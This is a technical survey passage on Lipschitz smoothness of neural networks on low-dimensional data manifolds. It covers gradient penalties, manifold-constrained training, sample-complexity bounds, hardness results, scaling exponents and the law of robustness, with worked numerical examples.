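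Jin and Rinard call their method manifold regularisation, but it penalises slopes in a tube around the manifold. If CIFAR-10 has 26 dimensions, the highest estimate of Pope and colleagues, then on average less than 1% of the squared length of a random change lies along the manifold, and the rest leads off it. Jin and Rinard's network kept 40% accuracy under a strong attack that could change each colour value by up to 8/255 of its range, but they could verify robustness to such changes for only 21% of test images. Random changes are a weak test of the worst direction because, in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, a function whose steepest slope is 100 has a typical slope of only about 1.8 in a random direction.

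### Penalising slopes between two datasets

The critic in a Wasserstein GAN has to be smooth for a different reason. Its scores measure the *Wasserstein distance* between the distribution P of real images and the distribution Q of generated ones, which is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn Q into P. If every real image were the point 0 on a line and every generated image the point 2, the distance would be 2.

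A search over all ways of moving the probability is impractical for images. *Towards Efficient and Unbiased Implementation of Lipschitz Continuity in GANs* (2019) gives the usual alternative, Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, by which the distance equals the largest possible value of

(average of f over P) − (average of f over Q)

among all functions f that are 1-Lipschitz on the whole space. *Lipschitz Generative Adversarial Nets* (2019) states a more compact version with a weaker condition. This is the condition described earlier, which *Understanding the Effectiveness of Lipschitz-Continuity in Generative Adversarial Nets* gives as

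f(x) − f(y) ≤ ‖x − y‖

whenever x is a real image and y a generated one.

Any plan for moving Q onto P matches real points x with generated points y. The average of f over the real points minus its average over the generated points equals the average of f(x) − f(y) over the matched pairs, which by the condition is at most their average distance. The smallest average distance over all plans is the Wasserstein distance, so the difference can't exceed it. Every 1-Lipschitz function also meets the weaker condition, and the best of them reaches this bound, so both conditions give the same maximum. The weaker condition applies only to pairs of one real and one generated image, so it doesn't require the critic to be smooth on the real data.

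But the generator learns from the critic's slope, which the weaker condition doesn't determine. In the example with points at 0 and 2, the best critic has f(0) = 2 and f(2) = 0. Under the weaker condition, it could be flat around 2, and the generator would get no signal about which way to move its images. A critic that is 1-Lipschitz everywhere can never be steeper than 1, so to fall by 2 over a distance of 2 it must have slope −1 all the way. *On the regularization of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) shows more generally that the best critic rises in a straight line with slope 1 from a generated point to the real point matched with it in the optimal transport plan.

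This motivates the *gradient penalty* of Gulrajani and colleagues (2017). At each training step, their method draws a real image and a generated one, picks a random point on the line between them, and adds a constant multiple of (‖∇f‖ − 1)² at that point to the critic's loss. Most of these points are blends of two images, so they lie outside the supports of both the real and generated distributions.

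The argument applies only to real and generated images matched by the optimal transport plan, but in practice the method pairs them at random. Suppose the real points are 0 and 10 and the generated ones are 1 and 9. The plan with the smallest total distance matches 0 with 1 and 10 with 9, and an optimal critic can be flat between 1 and 9. If the method pairs 0 with 9, it penalises the critic for not having a slope of 1 in that flat region. A penalty that applies only to slopes above 1 avoids this.

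Neither version guarantees that the critic's slope stays within the limit, because each checks only randomly chosen points on randomly chosen lines. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that the standard duality theorem concerns a slope limit over the entire space, and that controlling the slope does not ensure that training finds the best critic.

A related method from image reconstruction directly uses the network's slopes off the data. It trains a 1-Lipschitz network to separate real images from crude reconstructions. Brau and colleagues explain that, under a manifold assumption, the ideal network computes the distance to the data manifold. This distance is zero everywhere on the manifold, so it provides useful information only off the manifold.

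### Limiting the steepest slope on the manifold

Cerviño and colleagues replace the average slope of manifold regularisation with the maximum. They look for the network with the smallest ρ such that

- the average loss is at most a chosen target c, and
- ‖∇_M f(z)‖² ≤ ρ at every point z of the manifold.

The manifold Lipschitz constant is then at most √ρ, provided that the second condition really holds everywhere.

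That condition consists of infinitely many constraints, one for each z. The standard treatment gives each constraint a *multiplier*, a price for violating it. Let μ be the multiplier for the loss, and λ(z) the multiplier for the slope at z. With N samples x₁, …, x_N, the quantity to minimise over the network's weights is

μ · (average loss − c) + (1/N) Σ λ(x_n) ‖∇_M f(x_n)‖²,

while the multipliers adjust to make it as large as possible. The λ values must average 1. (In the full expression, ρ is multiplied by 1 minus the average of λ, so any other average would let ρ run off without limit.)

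The adjustable weights turn an average into a maximum. Suppose the squared slopes at three samples are 1, 1 and 4. With equal weights, their average is 2 and the method is ordinary manifold regularisation. The weighted average is largest when λ = (0, 0, 3), which gives 12/3 = 4, the largest squared slope.

Training repeats four steps:

1. Change the network's weights slightly to lower the quantity above.
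2. Raise μ if the average loss is above c. Lower it if the loss is below c, but never below zero.
3. Raise each λ(x_n) in proportion to the squared slope at x_n.
4. Replace the λ values with the closest non-negative ones that average 1.

Step 3 adds weight to samples where the network is steep, and step 4 removes weight from samples where it is flat, so training gradually concentrates on the steepest regions. The method estimates the slope at a sample as the largest ratio of output difference to distance between the sample and any of its neighbours.

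Step 1 can use these slopes directly or replace the second term with a Laplacian penalty weighted by the λ values. The theorem that justifies the weighted Laplacian assumes that λ varies smoothly and stays above some positive minimum. These assumptions conflict with the method's aim. For a similar problem with a limit on the ambient constant, Krishnan, Al Makdah and Pasqualetti (2020) proved in *Lipschitz Bounds and Provably Robust Training by Laplacian Smoothing* that the best multiplier is zero wherever the slope is below the limit, so smoothing acts only at the steepest places. Cerviño and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions on λ may be hard to satisfy, so they offer the direct version, which takes more computation.

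### Does limiting the steepest slope help?

Cerviño and colleagues tested how well the method copes with a flawed graph by widening the graph's scale in the two-moons problem described earlier, so that more links wrongly joined the two moons. With no wrong links, the limit on the steepest slope and the penalty on the average slope both classified every point correctly. With only two, the penalty made errors, while the limit still gave 100% accuracy with 217 and failed only at 251. They report no figures below 100%, so it is unclear how badly each method failed.

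They also ran three experiments on robots and navigation. In the first, a network predicted how far a ground robot would stray from the path given by a physical model. In the second, a network predicted a quadrotor's next state from nine measurements of its position, velocity and acceleration. It was trained on one 12-second flight and tested on another. In the third, a simulated navigation task, an agent learned from two example paths and a grid of unlabelled positions, then had to get past obstacles to reach a goal.

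| Task | No smoothing | Weight decay | Average slope | Steepest slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground robot on grass, error | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Ground robot on pavement, error | 0.0120 | 0.0065 | 0.0045 | 0.0032 |
| Quadrotor, error | 0.00666 | 0.00734 | 0.00625 | 0.00237 |
| Navigation, successes out of 100 | 85 | 66 | 77 | 94 |

Limiting the steepest slope worked best every time, and on the quadrotor it cut the error by almost two thirds. Navigation is the clearest example of why distance along the manifold can be the right measure. Two positions on opposite sides of a wall are close in a straight line, but the agent should act differently at each.

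These results are weaker evidence against ambient smoothness than they look. Cerviño and colleagues call the weight-decay column ambient regularisation, but weight decay only discourages large weights, without bounding the Lipschitz constant. The experiments included no network built to be 1-Lipschitz for comparison. The ground-robot tests had only 25 trajectories on grass and 24 on pavement. The quadrotor task has nine inputs, while an ImageNet photograph has 150,528 and may have no neighbours close enough to estimate a slope along the manifold.

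### From samples to a guarantee

The method limits slopes at the samples, while the stated goal is to limit them on the whole manifold. Cerviño and colleagues prove that the two nearly agree when there are enough samples, but their proof relies on a flawed assumption. As printed, it requires the gradients of two networks at the same point to differ by at most G times the difference in their outputs. They say this holds for networks built from smooth functions such as the hyperbolic tangent, but it fails for tanh(x) and −tanh(x) at x = 0, where the outputs are equal and the slopes are 1 and −1.

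A more natural assumption compares two points instead of two networks. Suppose that the size of the gradient along the manifold changes by at most G per unit of distance travelled, that it is at most L at every sample, and that every point of the manifold is within a distance ε of some sample, measured along the manifold. Walking from the nearest sample to any point z can then raise the slope by at most Gε, so

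‖∇_M f(z)‖ ≤ L + Gε for every z in M.

With L = 1, G = 10 and ε = 0.1, the manifold Lipschitz constant is at most L + Gε = 2. This bound cannot be improved in general, because between two samples 2ε apart on a line, the slope can rise from L at rate G until it reaches L + Gε halfway, then fall back to L.

More samples reduce ε, but slowly, because the gaps between even well-spread samples shrink only like n^(−1/d). For n = 50,000, n^(−1/d) is about 0.004 when d = 2 and 0.58 when d = 20. In 20 dimensions, halving the excess Gε takes about a million times as many samples. Random samples do slightly worse because they leave some gaps wider than others.

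A ReLU network with kinks on the manifold has no finite G, because its slope jumps at each kink. It can be flat at two samples and still rise by 1 and fall back within a distance of 0.01 between them, a slope of 200. Networks built from smooth functions do have a finite G, but G is the Lipschitz constant of the gradient, and the guarantee requires a bound on it everywhere on the manifold. The practical way to get one is from the layers' weights, and that bound covers the whole ambient space. A guarantee meant to concern only the data therefore depends on a global limit on how fast the slope changes.

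Krishnan and colleagues limit only the function's values at the nodes of a graph, so they don't address its slopes between samples. In their illustration, a new input takes the value of the nearest node. This function jumps at the border between two nodes' regions, so it is not Lipschitz. If the limit holds for every pair of nodes, the extension theorems provide a function with the same values at the nodes and the same Lipschitz constant, but that function is smooth everywhere, not just on the data.

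### How steep are trained networks on their data?

Ordinary networks, trained with no limit on their slopes, give some idea of how much a global bound overstates steepness on the data. Most of the gap of 40 orders of magnitude that Khromov and Singh found for ResNet50 was present before training. The bound was already about 10²⁷ at that point, which they attribute to the network's depth.

Training makes networks steeper on the data. In a small fully connected network with 256 units per hidden layer, the steepest slope at the training points grew 63-fold during training and the product bound grew 66-fold. With 65,536 units per hidden layer, the slope grew 40-fold but the bound grew only 10-fold. The change in the product bound therefore doesn't reliably indicate how much the slope on the data has changed.

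Measuring slopes at the data takes a lot of compute and gives only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant for the support. ImageNet has about 1.2 million training images, and the matrix of slopes for each one has 1,000 rows and 150,528 columns. Khromov and Singh estimate that calculating all these matrices for one version of a network takes almost as much compute as training the network.

They argue that the lower bound is still close to the true value, because networks tend to be steepest near class boundaries, which run close to training examples. Their two-dimensional toy problem, described earlier, supports this, but its classes are Gaussian clouds that fill the plane, so d equals D and there are no normal directions. The toy problem therefore cannot show how steep a network is in directions that lead off a lower-dimensional manifold.

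Brau and colleagues measured how a network's margin changes on a straight path from a single CIFAR-10 photograph to the decision boundary. An ordinary 56-layer ResNet had a margin of 10.2 at the photograph and lost all of it within a distance of about 0.07, an average slope of nearly 150. A 1-Lipschitz network had a margin of only 0.34, thirty times smaller, but this was enough to guarantee its answer within a certified radius of about 0.24, more than three times the distance at which the ordinary network's answer changed.

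## What does low dimension guarantee about generalisation?

A network can vary slowly everywhere and still give wrong answers between its training points. Its accuracy there also depends on the *target*, the function that gives the correct output for each input. If the target is Lipschitz on the data manifold, each training example constrains the correct outputs for all nearby data points, and covering a low-dimensional manifold takes far fewer examples than covering the ambient space.

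### Covering the manifold

The *covering number* of a set is the smallest number of balls of radius ε that cover it. For a flat d-dimensional region of volume V, it is V/ε^d, up to a factor that depends on d. Ignoring that factor, a region with V = 1 needs about 100 balls of radius 0.1 in 2 dimensions and 10^20 in 20 dimensions. A curved manifold needs about as many as a flat region if ε is well below the manifold's reach.

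Suppose that the target f has Lipschitz constant L on the support, and that each training label is the value of f plus random noise with variance σ². A simple way to predict f(x) is to average the labels of all training points within a distance h of x. If n training points are spread evenly over the manifold, about n·h^d/V of them lie that close. Their true values differ from f(x) by at most Lh, and averaging divides the noise variance by the number of points, so the expected squared error is at most about

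L²h² + σ²V/(n·h^d).

A larger h averages away more noise but brings in points whose values differ more from f(x). The two terms are equal when h^(2+d) = σ²V/(L²n), and the squared error is then of order n^(−2/(2+d)). Solving for n instead, a squared error of E takes a number of examples proportional to

σ² · V · L^d / E^(1+d/2).

The table gives the factor by which n must grow after each change. Its last column treats the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image as if they could all vary independently.

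| Change | d = 2 | d = 20 | d = 3,072 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the squared error | 4 | 2,048 | about 10^463 |
| Double the target's Lipschitz constant | 4 | about 1 million | about 10^925 |
| Double the volume of the support | 2 | 2 | 2 |

No method has a better exponent than simple averaging. Kpotufe (2011), in *k-NN Regression Adapts to Local Intrinsic Dimension*, proved that for the hardest Lipschitz target, the squared error of any method shrinks no faster than n^(−2/(2+d)) and depends on L in the same way as here. Only distances between data points enter the calculation, so L is the Lipschitz constant on the support, and the target's behaviour elsewhere is irrelevant.

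The dependence on d fits Pope and colleagues' finding that networks needed more training images when the dog images were generated from more free inputs. But if we know only that the target is Lipschitz, a dimension of 20 still guarantees little at realistic sample sizes. With a million examples, n^(−2/(2+d)) is 0.001 for d = 2 and 0.28 for d = 20.

### Learning without being told the manifold

The averaging method uses only straight-line distances in the ambient space, so we can use it without knowing where the manifold is. But it needs a good value of h, which depends on d. The k-nearest-neighbour method fixes the number of neighbours instead, so the radius adjusts automatically. *Training Neural Networks to be Locally Adaptive* (2026) explains that the k nearest of n points lie within about (k/n)^(1/d) of x, where d is the dimension of the data near x.

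The best k still depends on d. It is of order n^(2/(2+d)), which for a million examples is 1,000 when d = 2 and 3 or 4 when d = 20. Kpotufe's rule chooses k separately at each point, increasing it while the squared distance to the k-th neighbour stays below a noise term proportional to 1/k. In high dimensions even the nearest neighbours are far away, so the rule stops at a small k. The rule needs a rough guess at the noise level but no estimate of d, and it nearly attains the best rate for the dimension around each point. It therefore suits data made of pieces with different dimensions, as images seem to be.

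Smoother targets are easier to learn. In *Local polynomial regression on unknown manifolds*, Bickel and Li (2007) fit a polynomial to the points near x. If the target has p bounded derivatives, the squared error is of order n^(−2p/(2p+d)). For d = 20, halving this error takes 2,048 times as much data when p = 1, but only 64 times as much when p = 2.

They fit the polynomial in the original D coordinates, as if the data filled the ambient space. This works because the error from approximating f depends on how far away the neighbours are, and the number of neighbours within that distance depends on d. The only requirement on the manifold is that distance along it is roughly proportional to straight-line distance at close range, which a positive reach ensures. The points may lie slightly off the manifold, as long as they are much closer to it than h.

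In a simulation, Bickel and Li computed three input variables from a single hidden one and drew 200 samples. A fit to all three inputs did almost as well as a fit to the hidden variable, and moderate noise in the inputs made little difference. *Multiscale regression on unknown manifolds* (Liao, Maggioni and Vigogna, 2021) extends the approach to targets that are smoother in some places than in others, and gets the best possible rates up to logarithmic factors.

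The ambient dimension D can still appear in the constants. *Non-Asymptotic Uniform Rates of Consistency for k-NN Regression* (2017) bounds the error at all points of the manifold at once, and its theorem requires k to be at least 256·D times two logarithmic factors. For CIFAR-10, k would have to exceed 786,000, but the training set has only 50,000 images. The requirement comes from the method of proof, and k-NN regression may work well with far fewer neighbours, but the theorem gives no guarantee for a dataset of that size.

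### What a network can represent

Similar rates hold for the size of a network. Let β measure the smoothness of the target, with β = 1 for a Lipschitz function and β = 2 for one whose slopes are also Lipschitz. *Deep ReLU network approximation of functions on a manifold* (Schmidt-Hieber, 2019) proves that a ReLU network can come within ε of such a target everywhere on a d-dimensional manifold using about ε^(−d/β)·log(1/ε) nonzero weights. Ignoring the logarithm, W weights therefore give an error of order W^(−β/d). For d = 20, halving the error takes about a million times as many weights when β = 1 and about 1,000 times as many when β = 2.

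Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Nonparametric Regression on Low-Dimensional Manifolds using Deep ReLU Networks*, build such a network as follows.

1. Cover the manifold with balls whose radius is less than half the reach. The part of the manifold in each ball is then nearly flat, and projecting it onto a tangent space gives every point d coordinates. The projection is linear, so one layer can compute it.
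2. Compute the distance from the input to the centre of each ball, to find out which patches contain the input.
3. Divide each flat patch into small cubes, and approximate the target by a polynomial on each cube.
4. Multiply each patch's answer by an indicator that is 1 inside the patch and 0 outside, then add up the results.

Steps 3 and 4 require multiplication, which a ReLU network can only approximate. It uses the identity ab = ((a + b)² − (a − b)²)/4 and approximates each square with a sum of sawtooth functions. Cubes with sides of length s give an error of about s^β, and there are about s^(−d) of them, which gives the exponent d/β. Chen and colleagues also cite a lower bound showing that no scheme whose weights vary continuously with the target can improve the exponent.

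The constants depend on the shape of the manifold. The number of patches grows in proportion to V/τ^d, which also appears in the sample size for Fefferman and colleagues' test. In most versions of the theorem, the constants also grow with D.

In *Low dimensional approximation and generalization of multivariate functions on smooth manifolds*, Labate and Shi (2024) remove the ambient dimension D from the error bound by projecting the data into a lower-dimensional space. The dimension of that space then replaces the manifold's dimension d in the exponent, and they calculate it to be about 19,872·d for a d-dimensional unit sphere. Even for d = 1, this is more than six times the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. They acknowledge that the result is useful only when D is much larger than d, and expect that a better proof would reduce the number.

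These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not how to find them. They also concern smooth targets, whereas fitting noisy labels smoothly can take many more weights. Chen and colleagues prove that a network of the right size learns from n noisy examples with a squared error of order n^(−2β/(2β+d)), up to logarithmic factors. But the theorem assumes training finds the weights with the lowest training error, which gradient descent may not do.

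### A curve that is hard to learn on

Low dimension and bounded curvature are not enough to make learning feasible, meaning that the time and data it takes grow at most polynomially with the ambient dimension D. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (Kiani, Wang and Weber, 2024) proves this using a one-dimensional curve that bends gently everywhere but is too long for any feasible sample to cover. The paper measures curvature by the reach.

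If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the ambient space is a cube with 2^D corners, one for each string of D zeros and ones. A *Gray code* lists all these strings so that each differs from the next in one position. For D = 3, one such list is 000, 001, 011, 010, 110, 111, 101, 100. The curve passes the corners in this order, rounding each one with a quarter-circle of radius 1/2 that runs from the middle of one edge to the middle of the next. Its reach is 1/2 and its dimension is 1, but its length is 2^D·π/4. For an 8 by 8 pixel picture, the length is about 1.4 × 10^19.

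A Lipschitz target can take unrelated values near different corners, so learning every such target requires examples near most of the corners. The squared error still falls like n^(−2/3), the rate for d = 1, but only once n is large compared with the length of the curve. Kpotufe mentions space-filling curves as a case where the local dimension determines the error if k/n is small enough, which on this curve means exponentially small in D.

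The theorem of Kiani and colleagues is stronger, because it holds even when the target is a small network with one hidden layer. Their targets are *parity functions*. The label is 0 if a secret set of positions in the string contains an even number of ones, and 1 if it contains an odd number. Between corners, the network's output changes linearly between 0 and 1 as the sum of the coordinates in those positions changes. These targets are smooth. Their slope along the curve is at most √2, because only two coordinates change on any quarter-circle, and their ambient Lipschitz constant is at most √D.

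The secret positions all come from the first half of the string. A standard Gray code changes its last positions most often, so at a random point on the curve the first half almost always consists of exact zeros and ones. These look like independent coin flips. Two different parity functions agree on exactly half of all strings, so the average of any fixed quantity over the labelled data is nearly the same for almost every secret set. Measuring that average therefore rules out only an exponentially small share of the possible sets.

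An algorithm that learns only from such averages, each with limited accuracy, therefore needs exponentially many of them. Gradient descent roughly fits this description, since it follows average gradients. Other algorithms need not rely on averages. With exact labels, for example, one can find a parity function by solving linear equations. Kiani and colleagues also prove a version that covers every polynomial-time algorithm, for a different set of target networks, assuming that a certain cryptographic generator of pseudorandom bits is secure.

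A slightly larger reach still allows the curve's length to grow exponentially with D. If the curve follows a shorter Gray code with each bit repeated 16 times, its reach is 2, twice the side of the cube. At D = 3,072 it can pass 2^192 corners, or about 6 × 10^57. The volume is forced to be at most polynomial in D only when the reach grows faster than √D, the length of the cube's diagonal.

### How a limit on volume helps

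Learning becomes feasible again if we directly limit the volume V to be at most polynomial in D. The covering argument, without the noise, then shows that about V/ε^d random examples, times a logarithmic factor, are enough to have one within ε of nearly every data point. The target is a network of fixed depth and limited weights, so by the product bound its Lipschitz constant L is also at most polynomial in D. Copying the label of the nearest example therefore gives an error of at most Lε at those points. Reaching an error of e takes about V·(L/e)^d examples, which is polynomial in D as long as d stays fixed.

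The polynomial guarantee is weak here because d is in the exponent. With V = 1, L = 10, e = 0.1 and d = 20, the number of examples is 10^40.

Kiani and colleagues trained networks in both settings. On a ten-dimensional sphere, 1,000 training examples gave a low test error whatever the ambient dimension. On the Gray-code curve, the networks learned parity functions only when D was small, even with fresh examples at every training step, and adding more layers didn't help.

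Nobody knows the volume of the set of natural images, so it is unclear which of the two cases is closer to real data. Also, d may not be fixed. When Kiani and colleagues shrank the images from 28 by 28 to 12 by 12 pixels, which divides D by 5.4, their diffusion-based estimate of dimension fell from 97 to 30 for MNIST and from 299 to 40 for Fashion-MNIST. Part of the fall may be estimation error, since the estimates for full-size Fashion-MNIST images varied widely between classes.

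### Does dimension set the scaling exponents?

A network's test loss often falls in proportion to W^(−α) as its number of weights, W, grows. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, propose that α is about 4/d. A ReLU network is linear on each piece of its input space. If W weights divide the manifold into about W pieces, each piece has a width of about W^(−1/d). A linear function's error on a smooth target is about the square of that width, W^(−2/d), so the squared error is about W^(−4/d). The approximation theorem gives the same exponent when β = 2. The argument gives a lower bound, α ≥ 4/d, because a target can be simpler than the worst case.

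They tested this by training networks to imitate random networks with 2 to 19 inputs. They measured d in the trained network's last hidden layer with the two-nearest-neighbour method, and the result closely matched 4/α. When the target was the sum of a function of three inputs and a function of six others, the loss fell about as fast as for the six-input function alone, even though the inputs had nine dimensions. For small image classifiers on CIFAR-10, 4/α again matched the measured dimension.

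For a GPT-2 language model, 4/α was about 53 but the measured dimension was above 90, which is consistent with the lower bound but far from equality. The dimension measured within a single passage of text was only about 7.

*Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (Bahl, Bresó-Pla and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test, because physics determines d exactly. The networks were trained to predict how likely particle collisions are to have particular outcomes, and an outcome with m particles has d = 3m − 4. In every process with three or more outgoing particles, the exponents for training data and compute were at least 4/d, but some were much larger. In one process with d = 8, the bound is 0.5 and the measured exponent for data was 0.94. Starting from the same small training run, an exponent of 0.5 would mean that reaching a loss of 0.001 takes 560,000 examples, but 17,000 were enough.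 Estimating d as 4 divided by the measured exponent would give about 4 instead of 8.

Processes with two outgoing particles did not follow the pattern. Bahl and colleagues suggest that the target for these processes has near-singularities, where it is so steep that a linear piece fits poorly. If so, the failure comes from the target's lack of smoothness and not from high dimension, since these processes have the lowest dimension of all.

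For language, the link to dimension looks weaker. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predict how the loss falls with more training text from two measurements: how quickly the correlation between tokens fades with distance, and how quickly the next token becomes more predictable with longer context. Their formula, which has no adjustable parameters and doesn't involve a manifold, closely matched the scaling exponents of models trained on two text collections. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found power laws in models trained on random walks through graphs, which are discrete data with no obvious manifold. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) proposes the stronger hypothesis that general mechanisms fix the exponents and the data change only the coefficients.

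The dimension inferred from an exponent also depends on the theory assumed. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) uses d = 2/α, which would lower the estimate for GPT-2 from 53 to 26. It describes such values as order-of-magnitude estimates because α also reflects how well training went. Measuring d directly can also mislead, because estimators can return plausible dimensions where the concept is undefined, as *Symmetry without a manifold* (2026) found in networks that learn modular addition.

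Dimension therefore seems to be a good guide to the slowest scaling to expect when a network learns a smooth function on a known manifold, but it doesn't explain the scaling of language models well.

### When the test data come from elsewhere

All these learning guarantees assume that test inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. Even then, a low average error allows large errors on rare inputs.

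Changing how often different inputs occur does limited harm if the new inputs stay on the manifold. Kpotufe's bound depends on the share of the training data that lies near the test point. In a region with a hundredth of the usual density, the method in effect has a hundredth of the examples. This raises the bound on the squared error tenfold for d = 2, but only by about half for d = 20.

Predictions off the manifold depend on the learning method. In the earlier example, the data fill the horizontal axis of the (x, z) plane and the target is x. A nearest-neighbour rule gives the same prediction at (1, −0.011) as at (1, 0), because moving straight off the axis doesn't change which training points are nearest. The function x + 100z fits every data point exactly, but at (1, −0.011) it equals −0.1, which has the wrong sign.

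## How large must a network be to fit low-dimensional data smoothly?

The approximation theorems give the number of weights a network needs to represent a smooth target, but training labels also contain noise. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) cites an estimate that about 3.3% of the labels in the most-cited datasets are wrong. A network trained to near-zero error must fit these wrong labels too, and fitting them smoothly can take far more parameters than fitting them without requiring smoothness.

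### The law of robustness

Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020), in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, conjectured that a two-layer network needs roughly one neuron per training example to fit noisy labels with a Lipschitz constant of order 1. Bubeck and Sellke then proved a version for almost any kind of network. It concerns n examples with labels between −1 and 1, and a class of functions with p adjustable parameters. The noise level σ² is the variance that remains in the label once the input is known, so no function of the input can have a lower expected squared error. A network whose training error is below σ² by a margin ε must have fitted some of the noise. With high probability, every such network in the class has a Lipschitz constant of at least about

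(ε/σ) · √(nD/p),

up to logarithmic factors. For a constant of order 1, p must therefore be about nD, whereas n parameters are usually enough to satisfy n equations. For CIFAR-10, that is 154 million parameters instead of 50,000.

A simple construction shows that this bound has the right order. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are almost always at least 1 apart if n is at most polynomial in D. One can centre a bump on each point, with the label as its height, that falls to zero at distance 1. The sum of the bumps fits every label with a Lipschitz constant of order 1, and storing the points and labels takes n(D + 1) numbers.

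The theorem requires the parameters to be of at most polynomial size. Without such a limit, a single enormous parameter could index a list of all the functions one might need, and Bubeck and Sellke construct a three-layer network that breaks the law in this way. Two-layer networks cannot break it, at least if their activation is piecewise linear like ReLU. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves the original conjecture for these networks up to one logarithmic factor. Each ReLU neuron puts a kink in the function along a flat surface, and kinks on different surfaces cannot cancel. A function with Lipschitz constant L can change its slope by at most 2L at a kink, so a small L limits how sharp each kink can be, even when the weights are huge.

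### Isoperimetry and the proof

The law also needs an assumption about the inputs. A distribution satisfies *isoperimetry* with constant c if, for every bounded function f with Lipschitz constant L and every t ≥ 0,

P(|f(x) − average of f| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−D·t² / (2cL²)).

In high dimensions, a smooth function is then nearly constant on almost all of the data. The uniform distribution on a sphere has this property, and so does a Gaussian whose points have a typical length of 1, for which c = 1.

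Suppose the labels are coin flips between −1 and 1, and take one fixed function f. Its average is at least 1 away from one of the two labels. With D = 100 and L = c = 1, the inequality implies that f reaches that label with probability at most 2·exp(−50), which is less than one in 10^21. To fit the data, f must reach that label on about half of the examples. Ignoring constants, the probability that f fits all n examples is therefore at most exp(−nD/L²).

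A class of N functions has N chances, so the probability that any of them fits is at most

N · exp(−nD/L²) = exp(log N − nD/L²).

This probability is tiny unless log N is at least about nD/L². A network with p parameters of limited size and precision can represent only finitely many functions, and log N is about p. So p must be at least about nD/L², or equivalently, L must be at least about √(nD/p). For approximate fits, Bubeck and Sellke show that a network whose training error is below the noise level must be correlated with the noise in the labels. By the same inequality, such correlation is unlikely.

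The argument also gives a guarantee about generalisation. If p is well below nD/L², a smooth network's training error cannot be much lower than its error on new data. A lower dimension weakens this guarantee because smooth networks can then fit noise with fewer parameters.

### Which dimension counts?

Isoperimetry can hold with the intrinsic dimension d in place of D. Bubeck and Sellke cite a theorem by Gromov that guarantees this if the *Ricci curvature* of the data manifold is everywhere at least a fixed multiple of d. The Ricci curvature in a given direction is the sum of the curvatures of d − 1 planes that contain it. On a sphere of radius 1, each plane contributes 1, so the sum is d − 1. For data spread evenly over such a manifold, the law becomes L ≥ √(nd/p), and a Lipschitz constant of order 1 takes about nd parameters. A solid cube is flat and also satisfies isoperimetry, so positive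 curvature isn't essential.

Nobody has shown that photographs satisfy isoperimetry. If the classes form separate pieces, a function can be 0 on one piece and 1 on another without being steep, so the inequality fails for the data as a whole. Bubeck and Sellke allow for this by requiring isoperimetry only within each piece, provided there are enough examples relative to the number of pieces.

A single dominant direction is harder to deal with because it limits d/c, the ratio that enters the bound. Suppose photographs lie at a typical distance of 1 from their mean, and overall brightness accounts for a fifth of the squared distance. Position along the brightness direction is then a function with L = 1 and variance 0.2. Isoperimetry limits the variance of such a function to 4c/d, so d/c is at most 20, however many other directions the photographs vary in. The ratio can therefore be much smaller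 than d, but it can also be larger. Bubeck and Sellke note that a d-dimensional sphere of radius r behaves as if its dimension were d/r², so a 20-dimensional sphere of radius 0.1 behaves as if it had 2,000 dimensions.

*A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) weakens the assumption to require only that large deviations become exponentially rare, which allows distributions with heavier tails. The law holds unchanged as long as p times a logarithmic factor is at most about 61n. For larger networks, the guaranteed lower bound on the Lipschitz constant falls to about n√d/p, so the number of parameters needed for a constant of order 1 drops from nd to n√d. With d = 20, that is about 4.5 parameters per example instead of 20.

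### Does the law apply to smoothness on the data alone?

Bubeck and Sellke state the law for the ambient Lipschitz constant. The earlier remark that it also holds for the constant on the support depends on a short derivation that is not in their paper.

Suppose a network f has Lipschitz constant L on the support of the data distribution and may be much steeper elsewhere. Let F be the McShane extension of f from the support. F has Lipschitz constant L everywhere, so isoperimetry applies to it. A random input x lies in the support with probability one, so f(x) = F(x) with probability one and f is concentrated as tightly as F. The earlier bound on the probability that f fits the labels therefore still holds, with the Lipschitz constant now measured only on the support.

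One cannot apply the finished theorem directly to F, because F may not be a network in the class and might take many more parameters to represent. The derivation therefore uses F only to bound the probability for f, and the count N still refers to the original networks.

Peter points out that the proof only requires distance to be a metric. It therefore also works with distance measured along the manifold, provided isoperimetry holds for that distance, as it does under Gromov's curvature condition. In that case, even the manifold Lipschitz constant, which is never larger than the other two, must be at least about √(nd/p).

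### Predictions for MNIST and ImageNet

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with 2018 experiments by Madry and colleagues, who trained networks of various sizes to resist small changes to MNIST digits. Robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters, and reached about 95% at 3 million. MNIST has n = 60,000 training images, so if its effective dimension d is between 15 and 150, nd is between about 10^6 and 10^7, which is much closer to the observed sizes than n alone.

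For ImageNet they took n to be 14 million and guessed an effective dimension a couple of orders of magnitude below the number of pixel values. This gives 10^10 to 10^11 parameters, compared with 10^8 to 10^9 for the robust networks of the time. They suggested that good robust ImageNet models might not exist yet simply because networks were too small.

They call the comparison highly speculative. The effective dimension is uncertain, and so is the noise level, which they tentatively equate with the error of a good ordinary model. The law relates training error to the Lipschitz constant, while the experiments measured robust accuracy on test images. The law also uses straight-line distance, whereas the attacks limited the largest change to any pixel.

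Later models are smaller than the ImageNet prediction. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Lapid and colleagues (2026) tested 17 robust ImageNet classifiers with 23 to 198 million parameters. They used 1,000 images and AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, allowing each pixel value to change by up to 4/255 of its range. The best classifier, with 197 million parameters, kept 61.4% accuracy under attack, compared with 79.0% on unaltered images. Larger models tended to do better, but training also mattered a great deal. Two versions of the same 88-million-parameter network, trained by different methods, scored 38.8% and 57.7% under attack.

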